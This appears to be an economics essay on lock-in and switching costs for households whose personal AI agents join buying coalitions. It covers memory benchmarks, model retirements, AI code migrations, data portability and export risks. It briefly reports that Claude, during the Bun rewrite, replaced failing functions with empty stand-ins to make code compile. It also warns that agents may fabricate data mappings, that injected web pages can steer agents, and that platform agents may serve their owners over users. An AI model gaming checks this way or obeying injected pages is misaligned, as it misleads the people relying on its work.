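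When tasks do not depend on one another, experience helps far less. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of learning from past tasks on six benchmarks, with 50 tasks from each. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Experience raised scores by an average of 1.4 points when the agent stayed with one kind of task, about 0.75 points when it moved through the six kinds in turn, and 0.9 points when the kinds were mixed together. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with experience, perhaps because it learned from too many failed attempts.

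Yan and colleagues also found that the best way of storing experience depended on the model. The method that helped GPT-5.4 most ranked last of the five methods on Gemini. If a household changes both its group and its model, its memory system could therefore be poorly suited to the new model, even if every record arrives intact.

The gains don't grow steadily either. In *Mem2Evolve* (2026), agents that started with a small memory from the same kind of task got most of the benefit, and enlarging the memory further added less and less. *Hippo* (2026) reports that when an agent keeps everything, its performance improves at first, then falls below that of an agent with no memory. Selecting and revising memories prevented much of this decline.

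If the household's agent behaves like this, *S* would rise steeply in the first weeks and then flatten, instead of growing by a constant amount minus obsolescence. Memory would therefore lock the household in early or not at all. A new group could also restore most of the lost performance with a few well-chosen records. An agent with a cluttered memory might even do better after leaving most of it behind.

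In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, had them play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. This makes it less likely that agents are quickly building deep skills that only their present partners can use. Several stronger models have come out since, so the finding may not hold for long.

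The people who use AI systems learn too. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The established users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after also controlling for model, country and type of use.

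This could be learning, but people who got poor results may have given up before six months, and early users may have been more skilled from the start. Even if it is learning, much of it is probably skill at explaining tasks to an AI system, which would be just as useful with a different one. Only skill specific to Claude counts as a switching cost.

### How quickly experience goes out of date

Agents lose some of what they have learned when their underlying model changes. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after its release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, after 14 months. It gives at least 60 days' notice. A platform or app can also drop a model while it is still available elsewhere. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* listed Claude Opus 5 for removal from the IT company's platform on 30 November 2026, although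 Anthropic will keep the model until at least July 2027. OpenAI removed GPT-5 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, though companies that build on OpenAI's models could often still use models removed from the app.

These dates show how often models change but not how much an agent loses each time. If a model lasts 13 months and its replacement destroys half the value of the household's specific capital, *d* is about 0.053, close to the 0.05 in the illustration. For *d* to reach 0.1, where lock-in never happens, each replacement would have to destroy about 73%. The largest loss from relying on another model's notes in Goyal and Ray's tests was much smaller, about 28%. Replacing models is therefore unlikely to prevent lock-in by itself, unless most of the capital's value is in the weights.

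Replacement can still create periods when leaving is cheaper. Suppose nothing goes out of date between replacements, but each replacement resets *S* to zero. With $1,000 added each month, *S* reaches $10,000 after 10 months, and the household is then locked in for three months until the next replacement.

Even a partial loss can make leaving worthwhile. If a new model would have to relearn the first group's unwritten habits anyway, the household saves nothing on relearning by staying. In the earlier illustration, that lowers its switching cost from $12,000 to $9,000, which is less than the $10,000 gain from leaving. The 60 days before a model's retirement could therefore be the best time to move.

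An agent's knowledge of its principal also goes stale, but nobody has established how fast. The 28% loss per period in *Beyond Provenance* comes from a simulation whose periods have no fixed length. If a period is three months, *d* is about 0.11, and a household adding $1,000 a month is never locked in. If a period is a year, *d* is 0.027, and the same household is locked in after about 12 months.

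Organisations forget as well. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studied how the labour needed to build Lockheed's L-1011 airliner changed as the company gained experience. Its estimates imply that Lockheed lost roughly 40% of its accumulated production experience each year. That corresponds to a *d* of about 0.04, at which lock-in would occur after 13 months in the $1,000 case.

The match with the invented 0.05 is a coincidence and is little evidence about agents. An aircraft maker forgets partly because experienced workers leave or change jobs, whereas an agent's notes stay as it wrote them. Forgetting also varies between workplaces, and some factories show almost none. Another difference is that manufacturers learn from each additional unit, so their learning depends more on how much they produce than on how much time passes. Suppose costs fall by a fixed percentage with every doubling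 of experience. A household's agent that handles 10 jobs a month doubles its experience in the second month, but after 16 months it needs another 16 to double it again. This also suggests that *i* is largest at the beginning.

### Better offers go out of date too

Fast change keeps *S* down, which favors the household, but it can also reduce *G* by shortening the time the better offer lasts.

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index of model capability for about a year after March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

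Suppose the second group's advantage of $100 a month comes entirely from using a better model. If the first group catches up after four months, *G* is about $390, and if it catches up after seven weeks, *G* is about $160. A household whose switching cost grows by $1,000 a month would be locked in within two weeks in either case. This would matter little, because its own group would soon have an equally good model. Lock-in matters more when it keeps a household from advantages that can last much longer, such as lower fees, honest handling of claims or better rules.

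The model can include this. Let *h* be the chance each month that the better offer disappears for good. *G* is then roughly *g*/(*r* + *h*), where *g* is the monthly advantage and *r* the monthly discount rate. The household escapes lock-in only if

*d* ≥ (*i*/*g*)(*r* + *h*).

With *i* at $1,000, *g* at $100 and *r* at 1%, the household avoids lock-in if *d* is at least 0.1 when the offer is permanent, or at least 0.2 when the offer has a 1% chance of disappearing each month. That risk lowers *G* to $5,000, so the household with a *d* of 0.125, which was never locked in with a permanent offer, is locked in after about eight months. Faster change protects the household only if it makes old habits and records obsolete much faster than it makes better offers disappear.

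### What a coalition would have to measure

Nobody has measured *i* or *d* for a coalition of personal agents. The benchmarks measure test scores, not the cost of replacing what an agent has built up, and they track a single agent rather than one that adapts to lasting partners. Retirement dates show how often models change but not how a change affects skills shared between agents. No figures exist for how quickly agents take on commitments for their principals, or for how long one coalition's offer stays better than another's. It is also unknown whether principals would notice their switching costs rising if their agents told them.

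A coalition, or an outside auditor, could estimate *i* and *d* from a few trials. After six months and again after twelve, it could place copies of some members' agents in an equally good group and work out what each household would have to spend or forgo before its agent did as well there. If the growth model is right, the two results are related by

*S*(12)/*S*(6) = 1 + *e*⁻⁶ᵈ.

In the 14-month case, *S* is about $5,180 after six months and $9,020 after twelve. Their ratio, 1.74, gives a *d* of 0.05, and either value of *S* then gives *i*. The trials would have to include commitments and reputation, which a copied agent cannot test just by doing the work. Different members would also need separate estimates, since an agent that negotiates for 40 neighbours builds up specific capital faster than one that only files claims.

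Early results would not be enough to tell whether a household is heading for lock-in. After three months, *S* is about $2,790 in the case that ends in lock-in and $2,500 in the case that never reaches it, where *d* is 0.125. Ordinary measurement errors could easily hide that difference. After twelve months the difference is clear, with *S* at $9,020 and $6,210, but by then the household heading for lock-in has less than two months left in which leaving would be worth the cost.

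## What makes leaving cheaper: automated migration and portability

The growth model assumes that a household's records, skills and contacts will stay as hard to rebuild as they are now. AI may make them easier to rebuild. An agent that picked up one group's claims procedure while filing claims could deliberately learn another group's, and it could also do the tedious work of moving.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that much of today's lock-in will disappear because AI will make any task very cheap if someone can measure the result. Most of the work of leaving a bank or a payroll provider consists of such tasks, including transferring old data, redirecting regular payments and notifying everyone concerned. Anyone can check whether the data arrived and the payment went through. An agent could match the old record format to the new one, test the connections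 and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. They write that lock-in consisting only of this labour "evaporates".

In their account, customers can still be locked in if they depend on information that the old provider doesn't export, such as the interaction history it used to train a better model, or if the people they deal with refuse to move.

Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents can connect two services even if one service's owner objects. Agents can translate between data formats and operate websites built for people. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. If the household's group refused to export its records, the household's agent could log in and copy every page it was allowed to see.

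That would not recover anything the group never displays, and the group could resist. Many services forbid automated access in their terms, and the internet company Cloudflare has a tool that sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to demand proof that a human is present. They think much will depend on whether the law treats an agent as its user or as a bot.

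### What automation would leave behind

Suppose that automation cuts the household's costs of replacing memory and relearning by 90% but doesn't affect its commitments. The second row of the table assumes that the household can get all its records. The third assumes that records worth $4,000 stay with the first group. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Memory | Relearning | Commitments | Switching cost, *S* |
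|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | $5,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Automation, all records available | $500 | $300 | $4,000 | $4,800 |
| Automation, some records withheld | $4,100 | $300 | $4,000 | $8,400 |

If the second group's better offer is permanent, it is worth $10,000, and automation makes leaving worthwhile whether or not the household gets all its records. If the offer has a 1% chance of disappearing each month, it is worth about $5,000, and the household leaves only if it can get all its records. If the offer lasts five years, it is worth about $4,500, and the household stays in every case. In the second row, commitments make up more than 80% of the remaining cost.

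### Two large software rewrites

The best evidence that migration can be fast comes from software. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the AI model Claude rewrote it in 11 days in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

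Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the answers down as a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others that had not seen its reasoning looked for mistakes. None of the first draft worked. Fixing dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 errors, and Claude worked through those and then the failing tests.

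Before release, the AI bill was about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

GitHub chose a more gradual method for the software that runs its Copilot agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company replaced the old code in about 14.5 weeks through 128 batches of changes, with human review. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. Toub, the engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that such a rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents." *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the AI cost at about $120,000 and says the work took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration, so its users never had to wait for the new version.

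These bills come to about 31 cents per line of old code for Bun and 15 cents per line of new code for GitHub. Anthropic says migrating a million lines used to cost $3 million to $4 million, or $3 to $4 a line. The comparison suggests a saving of roughly 90% or more, but it compares only the AI bills with the full cost of engineers, and the older figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool.

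### Why code moves more easily than trust

Engineer's Codex points out that rewriting software suits agents because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite that worked with either language and made more than a million checks on a single platform. Engineers can delete a failed attempt and start again, and nobody outside the company has to agree to the rewrite. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to the new Bun in June.

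Even under these conditions, Bun's rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For instance, Zig runs one kind of check in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the release version. One of these checks contained a step the program needed, so that step was left out too. In another fault, a temporary value that nobody had replaced cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

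A household that moves to a new group could run into similar faults. "Urgent" might mean the same day in the first group and within 48 hours in the second, and the agent might not notice the difference until a pipe bursts. Agents can also take misleading shortcuts. When Sumner told Claude to get all the code to compile, Claude replaced some functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. An agent told to get old records accepted might likewise fill in missing fields. Marro and Torr warn that agents can invent matches between two formats or leave out important fields, corrupting the data without any visible error.

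The household could build its own small test suite. Its agent could take 50 past claims and repair jobs, ask the second group's agents how they would have handled each one, and investigate the differences. This would reveal many hidden conventions before they caused harm, but it could not show whether plumbers will trust the household after it moves.

Catalini and colleagues distinguish the record of trust from the trust itself. The household can copy a list of 40 invoices paid on time. Repair firms start its jobs without a deposit partly because they expect the first group to deal with any dispute, and the household cannot copy that expectation. An agent that asks to be released from a guarantee also reveals that the household wants to leave, and it can't undo that disclosure if the attempt fails.

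Consent may still become easier to obtain. The household's agent could contact everyone who relies on its promises within a minute, propose a replacement guarantor and draft the documents. If those people also have agents, the ones who don't object could agree the same day. Automation helps much less when the other side gains by refusing. For example, the first group might gain if a delay kept the household paying fees.

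A group's past disputes are another asset that the household cannot take along. Each one makes similar cases easier to judge. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of having a person check a case is

*c* = *w* · *t* / (*S*ₕ · *χ*(*K*)),

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long the outcome takes to become clear, *S*ₕ is the checker's expertise and *χ* rises with the stock of past cases, *K*. If *K* grows enough to double *χ*, the cost halves. Suppose the first group can check a claim for $20 while a young rival needs $40. The household would lose $20 on every claim it filed after moving. That loss reduces *g* and does not add to *S*, because a newcomer to the second group would face it too.

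### What each layer of portability carries

Portability is the ability to take memory, records or reputation to another system and have them work there. It has several layers, so a household might be able to take its records out of one system but not use them in another.

| Layer | What it carries | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | Bills, invoices, messages and other stored files | Inferences without an entry of their own, and skills stored in a model's weights |
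| Memory import | A summary of facts and preferences, sometimes with full chat history | Habits nobody wrote down, and shared records |
| Communication standards | Ways to find agents, identify them and exchange messages or data | Private shorthand, reputation and promises |
| Recognition by the new group | Standing earned elsewhere | Obligations that other people must release |

AI companies now offer the second layer themselves. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* gives users a prompt to copy into their old assistant, whose answer they then paste into Claude's memory settings. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* calls moving this saved context the main challenge of changing assistants. Google launched a similar tool for its Gemini assistant on 26 March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for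 Switching From ChatGPT* (2026). Google's *Make the switch* explains that the tool also accepts a user's full chat history from another assistant as a compressed file of up to 5 GB. Google says that users cannot import project files.

The full history is probably worth much more than the summary, as Goyal and Ray's tests suggest. A summary also depends on what the old assistant can state about its user, and the company running it has little reason to make the summary complete.

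These tools aren't available to everyone. Google limits its import feature to adults with personal accounts and at one point excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). It has since launched the feature in the UK (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). The tools also move only one person's memory from one assistant to another, so none of them would transfer the household's share of a store that 3,000 households built together.

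For the third layer, Marro and Torr point to two complementary standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how agents connect to tools and data sources. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers how agents find one another, prove who they are and structure their messages. If both groups used these standards, the household's agent would not need new software to talk to its new partners. But a message standard does not define what the words in a message mean, so an agent could receive a correctly formatted request for an "urgent" repair and still send someone two days late.

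Standards can themselves create lock-in if one company controls them. Google has handed A2A to the non-profit Linux Foundation. Marro and Torr want agent software to include translators between rival standards in case the field splits.

The last layer depends on the new group, which has good reason to be cautious because an agent can fabricate two years of convincing invoices in seconds. If the plumbers and the electricity supplier digitally signed each record when they created it, the new group could check the signatures without trusting the household or the first group. It would also need assurance that the records were complete, since a household could present its 40 punctual payments and omit three late ones.

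The household should be equally careful about the new group. Catalini and colleagues measure a network's real size as *ρN*, where *N* is the number of apparent participants and *ρ* is the share that are genuine. A rival group that advertises 3,000 members would have only 1,200 genuine ones if *ρ* were 0.4, and an insurer would base its discount on the smaller number.

### Belonging to two coalitions at once

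A household that can join a second group without leaving the first doesn't have to replace everything at once. It can also avoid the collective switching cost. In the earlier example of a 100-member coalition, nobody wanted to leave first because a member who left alone gave up 99 and received only 20.

Now suppose that members can belong to both coalitions for an extra cost of 5. The first to join the rival keeps the 99, gains 20 and loses 5, for a total of 114. That member is better off even if nobody follows. Once all 100 members have joined, each can drop the old coalition, avoid the extra cost and receive 119. They reach the better outcome without conditional pledges or a leader.

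Agents should make such double membership much easier. Catalini and colleagues expect them to post to several networks and combine the replies, so users can join a new network without leaving the old one. The household's agent could likewise watch two groups' price records and answer messages in both.

Purchases are harder to share. The household needs only one electricity contract, and its consumption can help only one group earn a bulk discount. The household could still move one service at a time, as GitHub did with its software components. Electricity could go to the second group when the peak-hour promise lapses in spring, and insurance at its next renewal. With each move, the household would see whether the second group keeps its promises before depending on it for everything.

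A rule that members may not belong to any other coalition prevents all this. The first member to join the rival would give up the 99 and be back to 20. A coalition could also discourage joining a rival without a formal ban, by raising everyone's fee by 16 and refunding the increase to members who belong nowhere else. Those members would still receive 99, while someone who joined both coalitions would get 98. The refund would cost the coalition nothing as long as no one joined another.

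Exclusivity can have legitimate purposes. A supplier may offer a bulk discount only if the group promises a minimum amount of business. A group may also fear that an agent in two coalitions will reveal the highest price one of them will pay. Both reasons justify narrow rules, such as a commitment to buy electricity through the group until the contract ends, or a ban on using one group's bids in another. They don't justify forbidding a household that buys electricity through one group from getting its repairs through another.

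### Portability rights and whether people use them

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives some people a right to the first layer. It covers personal data that someone has provided to a company, where the company processes it automatically under a contract or with the person's consent. The person can obtain the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible.

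European data protection authorities interpret this to include data that people generate by using a service, such as smart-meter readings, but not what a company infers from it. A European household could therefore use Article 20 to take its consumption history to a new group, but not the first group's conclusion that the household won't wait more than two days for a plumber. Exercising the right must not harm the rights of others, which limits what the household could take from a shared store. Article 20 also doesn't oblige the new group to accept any of the data.

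Two newer EU laws go further in particular markets. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give users free, continuous access to their data, and large messaging services to work with smaller ones. It applies only to companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, normally those whose services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A buying group of 3,000 households is far too small, though the company that supplies its agents might qualify. The Data Act gives people access to data from their connected devices, such as thermostats and heat pumps, and lets them share it with others. It also requires cloud providers to help customers switch.

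The United States has no general federal right to portability. California's privacy law entitles people to a portable copy of their personal information from the businesses it covers, and a 2025 Utah law requires social media companies to let users share their data with competing services. Marro and Torr call such rules "reactive and narrow" and expect agents to provide portability sooner. They agree that the two approaches depend on each other, because a household that relies on its agent to copy web pages has no remedy if the group blocks the agent.

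Many countries have required mobile operators to let customers keep their number when they switch, which provides evidence of what such rights can achieve. Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, compared countries and found that the right increased switching and lowered average prices where transfers took no more than five days, but had no clear effect where they took longer. In *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, Park (2011) found that American prices fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes and by almost 7% on those with the most. Customers who stayed with their operator could also benefit from lower prices, like the developers who stay in Xie's model.

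However, a phone number is unusually easy to move. It is a single short record that every network recognises, and callers don't have to do anything. The household's records would be harder to move, even with an equally strong right to move them. Evidence from online platforms is also less consistent. Marro and Torr cite research linking lower switching costs to more switching and stronger competition, but they note that other researchers doubt this holds everywhere.

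People must also notice that a better offer exists, as the study of Medicare drug plans showed. Personal agents could make portability rights more effective, since an agent can check offers, request the data and complete the transfer without its principal having to remember that the right exists.

### Who controls the agent

All of this assumes that the agent serves the household's interests. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that the agents most people use will probably belong to large platform companies and serve those companies' interests. These companies already have the users and the data, and they need to earn back the billions they have invested in AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to tighten lock-in, because a company can design its services to work best with its own agents, and because an agent that has learned about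 its user over years gives better service than a new one could.

If they are right, a household might change coalitions easily but be unable to change agents. Marro and Torr also warn that agents may merely shift lock-in from individual services to the companies that run the agents. The same company might both supply the household's agent and operate its coalition. The agent might then never recommend leaving, even though it could arrange the move, and the household would have no other adviser that knew its affairs.

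The memory-import tools of 2026 weaken one part of the warning, because they let a new assistant start with some of what the old one knew. But they are weak evidence that companies will keep export easy. Google and Anthropic both advertise how easily users can bring their memories in, which wins them customers, while letting memories out loses customers. A provider that attracted most households through easy imports could later make its own exports slow or incomplete.

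Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates" that users would control and that would act only for them. An advocate could run on the user's home computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could watch for unfair treatment by services that match buyers with sellers, and switch to a better service. To make such agents possible, the researchers call for open standards, rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors, and public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own.

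An advocate would probably be somewhat less capable than the best platform agent, but the four-month lag of downloadable models would matter little in choosing an electricity contract. Computing power may matter more, because a household that owns its agent would still face the disadvantage against corporate agents that Kulveit describes. Ownership does mean that the household keeps its agent's memory when it changes coalitions, and that no one who benefits from the household staying decides whether to tell it about a better offer.

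### The risks of easy export

A complete export puts years of a household's records into one file. Anyone who breaks into the household's account could take that file in minutes, and the household might never find out. Marro and Torr note that a malicious web page can also trick agents into disclosing passwords or taking actions their users never wanted. An agent with permission to export everything is a particularly attractive target.

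Criminals have already abused the portability of phone numbers by transferring victims' numbers to their own accounts to intercept the security codes that banks send by text message. A long waiting period would give victims time to object, but the research on mobile phones suggests that slow transfers also remove much of the benefit of portability. Asking the household to confirm each export on a second device would take only seconds and stop many thefts.

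Marro and Torr propose more general safeguards. A signed document would list which services an agent may use, what it may do with the data and how often. Software would check every action against the document before the agent carried it out, and another system could halt the agent or undo its actions. The check has to be fast, and it must not raise so many false alarms that people approve everything without reading. The household's document might let its agent copy invoices to a named group but not send them anywhere else.

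Some records also concern other people. The price data that the household's agent helped collect includes what 40 neighbours paid their plumbers, and a guarantee reveals that someone else might struggle with a bill. The group could protect the neighbours by replacing names and addresses with broad categories before it exported such records, but this would make the records less useful to the second group, which could no longer verify who paid what.

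Easy export can also weaken a coalition's incentive to invest in its members. Chen, Qin and Lin's model suggests the coalition might neglect members' records, and it could also spend less on training agents that may leave with the results. Xie's model suggests that members themselves, by contrast, may invest more when export is easy. As a compromise, households could take their own records for free, and the coalition could charge departing members for recent training, up to what it had spent. If the coalition had spent $300 on training an agent and the training stayed useful for three years, a household that left after two would owe $100 for the remaining year.
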